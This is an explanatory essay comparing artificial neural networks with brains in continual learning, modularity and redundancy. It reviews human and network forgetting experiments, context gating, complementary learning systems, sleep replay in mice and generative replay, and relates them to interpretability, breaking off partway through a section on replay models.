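# Do Neural Networks Resemble Brains? Continual Learning, Modularity, Compression and What They Mean for Interpretability

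## What is being compared, and why it matters for interpretability

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Its design borrows from the nervous system, and researchers still argue about how far the resemblance goes. Much of the comparison concerns three properties of brains: they learn new things without losing most of the old ones (continual learning), they have parts that specialise in different jobs (modularity), and they contain a lot of duplicate or spare machinery (redundancy).

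Interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings in terms a person can understand. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 300 works in this field. One of the main reasons it gives for interpretability is that a network can do well on a test set and still have learned a bad solution, since test sets rarely cover everything the network will encounter in use. Someone then has to examine its internal workings, which might be easier if networks had, or could acquire, some of the properties of brains.

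### Units, neurons and how each learns

A unit in an artificial network does very little. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights store whatever the network has learned, and gradient descent sets them. A loss function L scores how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. An algorithm known as backpropagation works backwards from the output and calculates how much L would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight w then takes a small step in the direction that lowers L:

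w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size, and the cycle repeats with fresh examples. The rule has no term for anything the network learned earlier. If all the current examples come from a new task, the weights move to suit that task. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) describes how such updates can interfere with the way the weights encoded older knowledge. Severe loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting.

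Biological neurons are more complicated than artificial units. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points to the rich chemistry of real neurons, the variety of cell types and the physical constraints on brains, most of which standard artificial units leave out. Some neurons excite the cells they contact and others inhibit them, whereas a unit in an ordinary network can do both.

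A weight roughly corresponds to the strength of a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Synaptic plasticity is a long-term change in that strength. The review *Advances in two-photon imaging for monitoring neural activity in behaving mice* reports that neuroscientists currently believe plasticity is the main way the brain stores memories. The effect of a given change on behaviour is less clear. According to *Long-term potentiation*, an overview of fifty years of research on one form of plasticity, plasticity indisputably exists, but its role probably depends on the brain region and circuit.

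Nobody knows what rule determines which synapses change, and *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) lists the coordination of synaptic updates across the brain among the major open questions of neuroscience. Backpropagation is an unlikely candidate because it sends error signals backwards through an exact mirror image of the forward weights, and biological synapses generally run one way (Etter, 2025, *The brain as a blueprint*). But the exact mirror image may not be necessary, since networks that send errors back through fixed random connections also learn surprisingly well on various tasks. So brains probably do not run backpropagation, though they may still do something like gradient descent.

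A representation is the pattern of activity across many neurons or units that stands for an input or a task. With N neurons, each pattern is a list of N numbers, or a point in a space with N axes. The points often fill only a small part of that space. According to *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, task-related activity often varies in few directions relative to the number of neurons recorded.

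Dimensionality is the number of those independent directions. *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* illustrates it with three simulated neurons whose joint activity lies mostly on a flat plane, so that the dimensionality is close to 2 even though a point still takes three numbers to specify. To calculate it, one finds the principal components (perpendicular directions, in order of how much the activity varies along them), takes the share λ of the total variance that each explains, and computes

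d = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

If two dimensions each hold half the variance, the participation ratio is 2. If three dimensions hold 60, 38 and 2 per cent, it is 1.98. In *Dimensionality in recurrent spiking networks*, Recanatesi, Ocker and colleagues (2019) take a low value as a hint of a compressed code and a high value as a possible sign of flexible computation.

### The three properties

Continual learning means learning tasks or facts one after another while keeping earlier knowledge and building on it. A system that forgets nothing still fails at continual learning if its old knowledge never helps with new tasks.

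*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) gives the usual definition of a modular system, which is one made of subsystems with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. These subsystems are structural modules. A functional module is a group of units that jointly specialise in one job. A structural module need not have a job of its own, so researchers who have found one kind of module have not necessarily found the other.

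A system is redundant when some of its parts duplicate others or can be removed with little loss. Redundancy makes it possible to compress the system by removing parts while keeping its function. Compression can also mean encoding information in fewer dimensions or bits, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Suppose a thousand neurons carry only two independent signals, with five hundred copies of each. The dimensionality of their activity is 2. Keeping one copy of each signal and deleting the other 998 neurons makes the system five hundred times smaller, but the dimensionality is still 2.

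### The argument that joins them

Research on forgetting, on modular design and on shrinking networks has mostly gone on for reasons unrelated to interpretation. Räuker and colleagues noticed that each of these fields nevertheless produces things an interpreter could use. Add some common claims about brains, and the connections make up an argument in five steps:

1. Brains learn continually, are modular and are redundant.
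2. Under ordinary training, artificial networks are not good at continual learning.
3. Ordinary training puts no pressure on a network to form modules.
4. Methods that protect old learning or encourage modules make parts of the network specialise, and compression strips out parts that contribute little.
5. A network with specialised parts, and without idle ones, is easier to interpret.

Step 3 depends on how people build networks. The weights in a layer usually follow the same initialization and update rules, and every unit typically connects to every unit in the next layer, with no account taken of physical distance. In a brain, long connections take energy, and most neurons communicate with their neighbours. Salatiello cites simulations in which a penalty on connections was enough to produce modular networks. MIT researcher Ziming Liu reasoned similarly in *Seeing is Believing with MIT’s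 Ziming Liu*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that modules would let interpreters study a network one part at a time, and that brains have modules but artificial networks lack the pressure to form them.

One can dispute this step by defining "module" broadly. Salatiello counts every layer, and even every unit, as a module because each computes its own function of its inputs. This makes the claim that networks lack modules false almost by definition, but it does little to help someone divide a large network into a manageable number of parts with known functions. Salatiello also lists modules that emerge in training without anyone designing them, such as small circuits that help language models pick up a pattern from the text they are given. These circuits are a more serious objection because they suggest that ordinary training creates some pressure towards specialisation.

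Step 4 covers several techniques for reducing forgetting or dividing a network into modules. Some methods against forgetting let certain weights change more for one task than for another, and others add new units when a new task arrives. In both cases, Räuker and colleagues think the weights or units can naturally be labelled by task. Designers can also separate modules completely, for example into branches that never exchange information, or keep them connected and make them compete for access to information. One competitive method used attention, a mechanism that gives some information more weight, and it both made units specialise and reduced forgetting. Replay, however, retrains the network on earlier experience alongside the new and does not require any part to specialise, so a network could stop forgetting without becoming easier to interpret.

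Redundancy also fits the argument less neatly than the other two properties. Brains and ordinary networks are both redundant, and the networks often still work after most of their weights are removed. But people trying to interpret a network don't want more redundancy. Räuker and colleagues class unimportant weights and neurons as a hazard, because someone may spend effort explaining a part that does nothing. The hoped-for benefit comes from compression, which reduces redundancy and so makes the network less like a brain in this respect.

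In 2022, step 5 was a plausible proposal for research. A unit that serves one task is less likely to respond to unrelated features of several tasks, and a network with fewer connections has fewer paths to trace. But Räuker and colleagues say that research on continual-learning methods has not aimed to improve interpretation, and the few results they cite on whether pruning makes individual neurons clearer conflict.

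### Three levels of resemblance

Neural networks and brains can be alike in at least three ways. They have the same behaviour if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, or succeed and fail at the same tasks. They have the same organisation if similar parts hold similar representations and connect in similar ways. They have the same mechanism if the same process, such as a learning rule, produced and maintains that organisation.

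The distinction is adapted from one by the vision scientist David Marr, which He and colleagues explain with a cash register. The register adds numbers. It could represent them in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, each with its own procedure, and either gears or silicon chips could carry out the procedure. Marr's levels describe a finished machine, but for questions about learning it also matters how the machine came about, so "mechanism" here includes its history.

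Two networks can match at one level and differ at another, as a drawing of a skull shows. On the website Picbreeder, people bred images by selection over many generations. A small network generated each image by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took one such network, which draws a skull, and used gradient descent to train another to draw exactly the same picture. Position is the only input, so the picture shows all of each network's behaviour.

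The two networks behaved the same way, but the organisation and process behind that behaviour differed. Units in the evolved network tended to track recognisable features of the face, and changing a single weight made the mouth open smoothly. Units in the network trained by gradient descent formed a disorganised patchwork, and changing its weights distorted the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues suspect that training towards one fixed goal has much to do with this disorganisation, and they do not attribute it to gradient descent as such.

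The hidden difference affected what happened when training resumed. Lehman and Stanley retrained both kinds of network on the mouth region only, first towards an open mouth and then back to the original, repeating this cycle thirty times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face drawn by the other decayed. The open-mouth target was made by adjusting one of the evolved network's weights, which could have favoured that network. Targets from a separate image-editing program gave the same ranking, though some worked better than others. When the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, both kinds forgot badly. These toy networks, which draw one picture each, show that identical outputs don't determine internal structure, but they cannot show how common such differences are in large models.

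Whether a network and a person show "the same behaviour" depends on how the behaviour is described. He and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that identify objects largely by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. The two agree if the behaviour is described as "recognises objects", but differ if it is described as "recognises objects by their texture". Any claim that a network remembers as people do is similarly ambiguous until someone specifies which tasks, errors and kind of training it covers.

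### What each step requires

| Step | Level at issue | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brains learn continually, are modular and are redundant | Behaviour for continual learning, organisation for the rest | Heavy forgetting in people who train as networks do; brain regions without distinct jobs |
| 2. Networks are not good at continual learning | Behaviour | An ordinary network that retains old tasks about as well as people do on the same test |
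| 3. Ordinary training exerts no pressure towards modules | Mechanism, with organisation as the evidence | Modules that form reliably without special training |
| 4. The methods produce specialised parts or remove idle ones | Organisation | Networks that stop forgetting while no part specialises |
| 5. Such networks are easier to interpret | Organisation of the network alone | People who explain or predict the network no better than before |

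None of the steps requires a network to learn by the brain's own rule. Steps 4 and 5 do not strictly require brains, because any help that specialised parts give an interpreter does not depend on whether the cortex has them. The argument uses the brain to show that one system can combine the three properties, and to suggest ways of getting them. The brain's learning rule may still matter for the second purpose. He and colleagues raise the possibility that biological learning acts more locally than backpropagation, and that local learning tends to produce modules. If so, the organisation an interpreter hopes for may be hard to get without changing how networks learn.

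## Measuring forgetting in people and networks on the same task

People keep skills for decades, while a network can lose one in a single training run. The first two steps of the argument, that brains learn continually and ordinary networks do not, are based on this contrast. But the people and networks being compared have usually done different tasks. A better test gives both the same tasks in the same order and scores them the same way.

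### The A–B–A design

In an A–B–A experiment, a learner trains on task A, then on task B, and then returns to A for a test. Performance at the start of B shows how much learning A helped with B (transfer), and performance on the return to A shows how much learning B harmed what was learned on A (interference).

Here are two imaginary learners with invented accuracies, where 1 is perfect:

| Learner | End of A | Start of B | End of B | Retest on A | Transfer (start of B minus end of A) | Loss on A |
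|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.35 | 0.02 |

Ana can use most of what she learned on task A when she starts task B, but as a result she does worse on A when she returns to it. Ben starts B almost from scratch and forgets very little of A. Both finish each task with a score of 0.90, so an experimenter who looked only at final scores would think they had learned in the same way.

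The transfer score compares Ana with herself at the end of A, not with someone who learned B without ever seeing A, so a poor score could mean that A didn't help or that it made B harder to learn. Similarly, a drop at retest could mean that Ana has lost the answers to A or that she is giving the answers that were right for B.

### Plants, seasons and a shifted rule

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, ran this design on 305 people and 305 networks. The people used a dial to place fictional plants on a circle, first at each plant's summer location and then at its winter location. Each task had six plants, all with the same angle between their summer and winter locations, for example 120° clockwise. Participants had to memorise each summer location, but anyone who had worked out the angle could infer the winter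 location from the summer feedback they had just seen. Participants never received winter feedback for one plant in task A, so a correct winter answer for that plant meant they had generalised the rule.

After 120 trials, six new plants appeared and task B began without announcement. The rule stayed the same for 103 people (the Same group), shifted by 30° for 101 (Near) and shifted by 180° for another 101 (Far). After 120 trials of B, the original plants returned, with feedback for summer only so that nobody could relearn the winter rule.

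Accuracy was 1 minus the error divided by 180°, which makes random guessing worth 0.5 on average. That works for transfer but badly for interference. A person in the Near group who had completely replaced rule A with rule B would be only 30° out and would still score 0.83. So Holton and colleagues looked at the angle r between each winter response and the summer feedback, and estimated how often it came from each rule:

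p(r) = π · f(r; θ_B, κ) + (1 − π) · f(r; θ_A, κ)

Here f is a bell curve wrapped around a circle, θ_A and θ_B are the two rules, and κ sets how tightly responses cluster around them. The interference score π is the weight on rule B, from 0 for someone who has gone back to rule A to 1 for someone who now uses rule B throughout. The analysis excluded the 14 per cent of Near and Far participants who never learned rule B, since they had nothing new to interfere with the old rule.

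Each person had a paired network that received the same plants in the same order. It had 12 input units (one per plant), 50 hidden units and four outputs, which gave the summer and winter positions as coordinates. The network was linear, meaning its units lacked the usual nonlinear step. It still needed the hidden layer, because without one each plant would have had its own weights, and nothing learned about one plant could have helped with another.

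In people, similar rules led to more transfer and more interference. The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For transfer, d was large both between Same and Far (1.33) and between Near and Far (0.93). Near participants also showed more interference, as they were more likely than Far participants to use rule B on the old plants (d = 0.53). This effect was similar in the original sample (0.55) and the replication (0.50). The Same group has no interference score because its rule never changed, so the interference result only compares rules 30° apart with rules 180° apart. Interference must stop increasing with similarity somewhere before 0°, where the two rules are identical.

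The networks showed the same ordering in a much more extreme form. At retest, Near networks applied rule B to the old plants and had lost rule A completely, while Far networks returned to rule A with no interference. Effect sizes for transfer in the networks reached 85, mostly because the networks barely differed from one another.

People and networks match less closely in the details. When task B began, Far networks were about 0.94 less accurate than Same networks. A gap that wide means they were placing plants almost exactly opposite the right spot, where rule A would put them, so they were still using the old rule. The corresponding gap in people was only about 0.24, and their errors were scattered around the circle, so they mostly were not using rule A.

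Still, this test suggests that people are not immune to interference, since many of them overwrote an old rule after less than an hour. A very simple network with no special protection kept its old rule intact when the new one was different enough.

### Shared and separate subspaces

The networks are small enough for researchers to see why similar rules interfere with each other. After training on task A, the hidden-layer representations of that task's plants lay close to a plane in the 50-dimensional space of possible activity, because two dimensions are enough to describe positions on a circle. A flat region like this, with fewer dimensions than the whole space, is called a subspace.

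Holton and colleagues then asked whether the task B plants used the same plane. They measured the principal angle, which is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. If the columns of V_A and V_B are perpendicular unit directions that span the two planes, then

cos θ₁ = the largest singular value of V_Aᵀ V_B

An angle of 90° means that the planes are fully orthogonal. An angle of 0° guarantees only one shared direction, so it helps to know the number of dimensions too. In the Same and Near networks, the angle was 0° and learning B added no dimensions, so both tasks occupied one plane. In the Far networks, the angle was 90° and the number of dimensions doubled.

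The network forgets because it represents the old and new plants on the same plane. The output weights compute a plant's summer and winter positions from its place on that plane, and one set of weights can encode only one angle between the seasons. Training that changes this angle by 30° for the new plants therefore changes it for the old ones too. When the two groups of plants are on separate planes, the network can keep a different rule for each.

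The geometry of the answers also helps explain why the Far networks used a second plane. A complete answer is four numbers, two for summer and two for winter. Shifting the rule by 180° flips the sign of the winter pair, which makes every answer in task B perpendicular to every answer in task A. In general, a shift of δ puts an angle of δ/2 between the two sets of answers, which is 15° for Near and 90° for Far. The Far condition is therefore the best possible case for keeping tasks apart, and few pairs of tasks outside a laboratory will be perpendicular.

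Nobody recorded brain activity during the experiment, so it is unknown whether human brains do anything similar. Holton and colleagues do cite a recent study in which mice with more separate neural representations of two tasks showed less interference.

### Lumpers and splitters

Interference scores in the Near group formed two clusters. Holton and colleagues called the people who went back to rule A splitters and those who had moved to rule B (47.5 per cent of the group) lumpers. The group's average score fell between no interference and complete interference, but most people in it did not show partial forgetting.

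They reproduced the two types by changing the size of the network's initial weights. Very small weights produce almost no activity in the hidden layer at first, so training has to build representations around the structure of the task, which is called rich learning. Large random weights give every plant a distinctive pattern of hidden-layer activity before training starts. The output layer can learn to use those patterns while the hidden layer barely changes, which is called lazy learning.

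| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on rule B at retest | High, by definition | Low, by definition | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Change in accuracy when B begins | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Principal angle between the tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 0.5° | 75.1° |

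Lumpers were better at everything that depended on the rule, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants, so it is unlikely that one group was simply paying more attention. Splitters were also better at recalling whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study (90 per cent against 76), as expected if they had kept the two tasks separate.

On each measure used for both, the networks differ from one another in the same direction as people do, but the sizes of the differences don't match closely. A lazy network that loses 0.43 in accuracy when B begins has an accuracy of at most 0.57, little better than guessing, while splitters' accuracy fell much less. Initial weight size also has no obvious counterpart in the brain. Holton and colleagues tried networks with replay and other protections against forgetting, but none resembled splitters as closely as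 lazy networks did. It is unclear whether someone who splits on this task would split on another.

*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) also uses this task to compare modular and single networks, without treating it as a model of human behaviour.

### When blocked training helps people and harms networks

Perpendicular rules are not always safe, since networks did not do well with them in an earlier experiment from the same Oxford group. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) asked people to decide which trees to plant in two gardens. In one garden a tree's growth depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how branchy. Participants had to learn these rules from the points they received after each decision.

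Everyone had 200 training trials per garden. The blocked group did all 200 trials for one garden and then all 200 for the other. Other groups switched gardens every 20 trials or every two trials, and the interleaved group switched at random. Everyone then took a test on new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

The fully blocked group did better than the interleaved group (d = 0.47), even on test trials straight after a change of garden (d = 0.43). It had changed gardens only once in training. After interleaved training, people more often used one compromise rule in both gardens, such as planting trees that were both leafy and branchy. This rule works whenever the two gardens call for the same answer.

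Standard image-recognition networks showed the opposite pattern. With interleaved training, they quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on both gardens. After blocked training, they performed just as well on the second garden, but their accuracy on the first had fallen to chance.

Here the networks forgot badly even though leafiness and branchiness were independent dimensions, probably because the inputs overlapped. Each of Holton's plants had its own input unit and belonged to only one task, whereas the same kinds of tree appeared in both gardens and often needed different answers. Weight changes that alter the response to a leafy tree in one garden will also alter it in the other, unless the network makes proper use of the picture of the garden. The similarity of two tasks therefore depends on their inputs as well as their rules, and a result about one kind of similarity need not hold for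 the other.

In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, Beukers, Collin and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit of blocking with stories. The setting of each story, a brew house or a café, determined which event would follow which, and participants had to predict the next event from two options. They had to discover that the setting mattered. On a final test in random order, people who had trained in blocks of 40 stories scored 0.88, and people whose training had alternated between the settings scored 0.59, where guessing gives 0.50. A replication gave 0.90 and 0.65. A standard recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, again learned both story types with interleaved training but overwrote one with the other under blocked training.

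Beukers and colleagues explain the human result by proposing that people start a new representation when their predictions suddenly go badly wrong. This happens when a long block ends, but often not during constant alternation, because the learner never forms a firm expectation. The same idea might explain the plant task result, since a 180° shift is much more surprising than a 30° one, but that experiment did not test it.

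The tree and story experiments show that people can learn conflicting tasks in blocks without the collapse that standard networks suffer, but they don't show that people generally learn better in blocks. When Flesch and colleagues rotated the two rules so that each depended on a mixture of leafiness and branchiness and was hard to put into words, the training groups no longer differed in accuracy. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a review, lists sports, foreign languages and abstract mathematics as things people learn better with variety. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which interleaving usually beat blocking, by an amount that depended on how similar the categories were.

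### A network that learns when to switch units off

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, tried to build a network that reproduced the human pattern on the tree task. They changed ordinary training in two ways, one to make interleaved training harder and the other to prevent forgetting during blocked training.

The first change blurs the signal that tells the network which task it is doing. Each trial's signal carries over some of the previous one:

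s_t = (1 − α) · x_t + α · s_(t−1)

Here x_t is the true task signal, s_t is the version the network receives and α is the amount carried over. If α is 0.8 and the tasks strictly alternate, the signal for the current task settles at about 0.56 and the signal for the other at 0.44, so the network can hardly tell the tasks apart. In a long block, the correct signal climbs back to 0.99 within twenty trials of a switch. With enough carry-over, networks trained on interleaved trials used the same kind of compromise rule that people had used.

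The second change is context gating, which makes some hidden units available for one task and switches them off for the other. Interleaved training produces this gating without help, and about a fifth of the hidden units in the standard network came to serve only one task. Blocked training does not produce it, because the task signal stays constant throughout a block and the network can do the current task while ignoring the signal.

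To get gating under blocked training, the researchers followed each gradient-descent step with a step of Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. They used a version known as Oja's rule:

Δw = η · y · (x − w · y)

where x is the activity of the input units, y is the activity of a hidden unit, w holds the weights between them and η is the step size. The final term stops the weights from growing without limit. One task signal is always on when the other is off, so a hidden unit that develops a positive weight from one develops a negative weight from the other. A negative total input switches the unit off. While it is off it passes back no error signal, and training on the second task leaves its incoming weights from the stimulus alone.

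With gating alone, the network still performed the first task almost perfectly after learning the second. With both changes and only 200 trials per task, it did better after blocked training than after interleaved training, as people had. Its errors also resembled people's. The feature that should have been irrelevant influenced its choices more under interleaved training.

The model was designed to fit known results, so it shows one way the human pattern could arise but leaves open whether the brain works like this. It is also fairly sensitive to its training setup. Longer blocks brought back some forgetting, and the two learning steps needed careful balancing. The basic version depends on the task signal being the largest source of variation in the input, as it was for the simple blobs of light used in most simulations. With the actual tree images, training was unstable until the researchers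 restricted Hebbian learning to the connections from the task units. They tested only two tasks, and they note earlier work in which gating alone was no longer enough as the number of tasks grew.

### What can make the comparison unfair

Adults in a tree experiment have already seen many trees, whereas the 2018 networks began with random weights. Flesch and colleagues tested how much this difference matters. Before the main experiment, some participants arranged tree pictures by similarity, and those who already organised them by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked training than the others. The researchers then trained one network to compress and reconstruct tree images, without any gardens or rewards, and used what it had learned as the input stage of a second network. This reduced the second network's forgetting but did not remove it. Part of the human advantage in such experiments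 therefore probably comes from prior knowledge and not from a better way of protecting memories. For the same reason, an untrained network is a poor stand-in for a large language model, which has been trained on a huge amount of text before anyone teaches it a new task.

The networks also had far more practice than people. In the tree experiment, they received 10,000 trials per task, while people received 200. Holton's networks went through each person's schedule 100 times per phase and ended with almost no error, while people finished task A with winter accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. Training on B until almost no error remains gives a network more opportunity to overwrite A. The 2023 simulations provide some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because a standard network limited to 200 trials per task still forgot under blocked training. But that network needed different learning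 rates to learn so quickly, so the researchers matched the number of trials but not how much each trial changed the learner.

It is hard to give people and networks equivalent cues. Both saw a picture of the garden on every trial, but people know from experience that a change of scene often means a change of rules, and an untrained network doesn't. In the plant task, the only sign of a new task was a new set of plants. Researchers can change how much a learner forgets, without changing its memory, by supplying or withholding a clear task label.

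All these experiments are also short. Holton's took 35 minutes on average, which leaves no time for sleep or for slower processes that may strengthen memories over days. The ranking of training methods can also change over that time. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) cites research on mathematics practice in which interleaving lowered students' scores on the day and doubled them the next. A standard network's weights don't change overnight unless it is trained further, so a same-day test could favor either people or networks. A comparison meant to inform claims about lifelong learning would need to test people again on a later day.

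## Comparing the mechanisms that protect old learning

A learner can protect old knowledge by rehearsing it, by making the connections that store it harder to change, or by storing new knowledge elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers have methods of all three kinds, which they call replay, regularisation and parameter isolation. Neuroscientists have found something similar to each in animals, but it is much harder to show that any of them is the reason brains forget so little.

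### Complementary learning systems

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, affects new memories more than old ones. In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as HM, could barely form new memories of events afterwards and had lost many from the preceding weeks and months, but his older memories seemed intact. Rats show a similar pattern over days. In two experiments, rats performed at chance if their hippocampus was damaged within a day of learning, and much better if it was damaged later.

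In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) argued that memories must change their form or location over time. If the brain simply made a short-lived copy and a long-lived copy at the start, a longer wait before the damage could not improve an animal's later performance. Their explanation, complementary learning systems theory, has five steps:

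1. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns slowly. Each experience is only one sample of the world, and small changes to many connections average over many samples.
2. The hippocampus records a single experience quickly. It gives each one a distinct pattern of active neurons, even if two experiences are similar (pattern separation).
3. Part of the pattern can later reactivate the rest (pattern completion). Someone who once met a lion at a watering hole will remember the lion on seeing the place again.
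4. The hippocampus replays the experience to the neocortex, mixed with other experiences. Each replay changes the cortical connections a little.
5. After enough replays, the neocortex can retrieve the memory without the hippocampus.

The case for mixing old and new experiences in step 4 comes from artificial networks. McClelland and colleagues trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, repeated many times in mixed order, and the network came to represent similar things in similar ways. When they added the fact that a sparrow is a bird, still mixed with the old facts, the network correctly inferred the properties its other birds shared. In an earlier experiment without mixing, researchers taught a network one list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that paired the same first words with new ones, such as locomotive–banana. People who do this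 still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second, but the network lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) revised the first step because of an experiment in which the neocortex seemed to learn fast. Rats spent several weeks learning where in an arena to find food, with a different place for each of six flavours. They then learned two new flavours and their places from one exposure to each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats did not learn new pairs as quickly in an unfamiliar arena.

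Simulations reproduced this. A network that already knew about animals quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, without damage to its other knowledge. It took much longer to learn about a new bird that could swim but not fly, and it had to practise the old examples alongside the new one. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the neocortex's learning speed depends on what it already knows, and that it needs slow, mixed practice only when new information conflicts with old. This makes the theory more plausible, because much of what an adult learns in a day fits with existing knowledge, which would therefore need little protection.

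The theory does not specify which old memories accompany a new one. *Measuring integration of novel and pre-existing knowledge in hippocampus and neocortex*, a conference abstract, points out that the theory assumes massive replay of previous knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues consider three possibilities. The hippocampus might replay all the recent experiences it still holds, or only old experiences related to the new one. Or the neocortex might produce activity consistent with its general knowledge, without replaying any particular experience.

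### What sleeping mice show

Most direct evidence of replay comes from rodents. Hippocampal neurons called place cells fire when an animal is at a particular location. During later rest or sleep, the same cells fire again in sequence, about 20 times faster, in short bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. Kumaran and colleagues cite studies in which disrupting ripples impaired rats' memory consolidation. *Electrophysiological mechanisms of human memory consolidation* reports that people's memory improves when the smells or sounds that accompanied the original learning are repeated during sleep. These experiments suggest that replay strengthens the memory being replayed. The theory also requires a separate claim, that replay stops new learning from damaging other memories.

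In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied old and new memories together. They recorded large groups of hippocampal neurons in mice during natural sleep. Mice sleep with their eyes open, so the researchers could also track pupil size. In non-REM sleep, the pupils contracted and dilated in a cycle of about a minute. The hippocampus replayed recent experiences mainly while the pupils were contracted and older ones mainly while they were dilated.

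The researchers then disrupted ripples in one of these states at a time. *Window to the soul* (Chang and Tang, 2025), by two members of the team, describes the procedure. Mice learned which hole in a board hid a sugar reward, then slept for two hours while a computer detected ripples as they occurred and triggered light to disrupt them. Mice whose ripples were disrupted in the contracted state could not find the reward afterwards. Disrupting ripples in the dilated state had no effect on behaviour. In another version, mice that had known one reward location for several days learned a new one. Disruption in the contracted state impaired memory for the new location but not for the old one.

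*How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, presents the two states as a way to keep old and new memories from getting mixed up. The timing fits this explanation, but the disruption experiments mostly tested whether new memories depend on ripples in the contracted state, and showed that they do. To show that old memories depend on replay in the dilated state, researchers would have to block that replay, teach the mice something that conflicts with an old memory, and find that the old memory is impaired.

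Disrupting ripples in the dilated state comes closest to such a test, and it did no visible harm. But Chang and Tang describe it as a control to check that memory for the new location depended specifically on the contracted state, so it may not have been a fair test of old memories. A memory several days old may also depend less on the hippocampus, or two hours without replay may be too short to damage it. It is equally possible that replay in the dilated state does something other than protect memories. Testing the benefit of keeping the two kinds of replay apart would require a separate experiment that forces old and new memories into the same state.

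Separate states may still be compatible with mixed practice. A one-minute cycle allows dozens of alternations in two hours of sleep, whereas networks forget when they are trained in single long blocks. Whether this counts as mixing depends on how much the connections change within each half of the cycle, and nobody knows that.

A 2025 preprint, *Interleaved Replay of Novel and Familiar Memory Traces During Slow-Wave Sleep*, proposes much faster alternation between new and old memories. During slow-wave sleep, cortical neurons switch between active "Up" states and silent "Down" states. The preprint combines a detailed simulation with recordings from the cortex of a mouse that had explored a familiar environment and then a new one. Replay of the new environment tended to occur near the beginning or end of an Up state, when ripples arrived from the hippocampus, and replay of the familiar one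 in the middle. This evidence is more relevant to the theory because it concerns the neocortex, where new learning is predicted to threaten old. But the claim that this arrangement prevents forgetting depends on the simulation, because recordings of when replay happens can't show what would happen without it.

In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, González, Sokolov and colleagues simulated the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. A new memory damaged old ones in the model, and simulated sleep then reversed the damage. Golden, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep to forget*, base their simulations on recent evidence that two kinds of wave compete during slow-wave sleep, one strengthening memories and the other weakening them. If so, sleep probably helps to select memories as well as protect them.

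Evidence from people is more limited. *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans* (Dash, Claudino and colleagues, 2026) also linked replay to smaller pupils, but its 25 participants were awake and had just practised a new sequence of movements.

### Stored and generated replay in networks

The simplest form of replay in a network is to keep some old examples and mix them into later training. Kumaran and colleagues note that this kind of replay was critical to the first network to reach human-level performance across a wide range of Atari games. The network learned while it played, so without stored experience it would have trained only on what was happening in the game at that moment.

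As tasks accumulate, a store of old examples has to grow or keep fewer examples of each task. Generated replay avoids this by training a network to produce new examples that resemble the old ones. But the generator also learns one task after another, so it can forget too. According to *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (Jun, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025), one well-known method saves a separate copy of its generator after every task, which is inefficient and unlike anything in a brain.

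Jun and colleagues built a network with a part for each half of the theory. An autoencoder, which compresses an image into a code of 48 numbers and reconstructs the image from it, represented the neocortex. A modern Hopfield network, which stores patterns and can settle from random noise into one of them, represented the hippocampus. The researchers trained the system on handwritten digits in stages of two digits each, beginning with 0 and 1. After the first stage, they stored the codes of about 600 images in the Hopfield network. In later stages, the Hopfield network retrieved codes, the autoencoder turned them into images, and the researchers mixed these with images of the new digits for training. A mixture of about half old and half new worked best.

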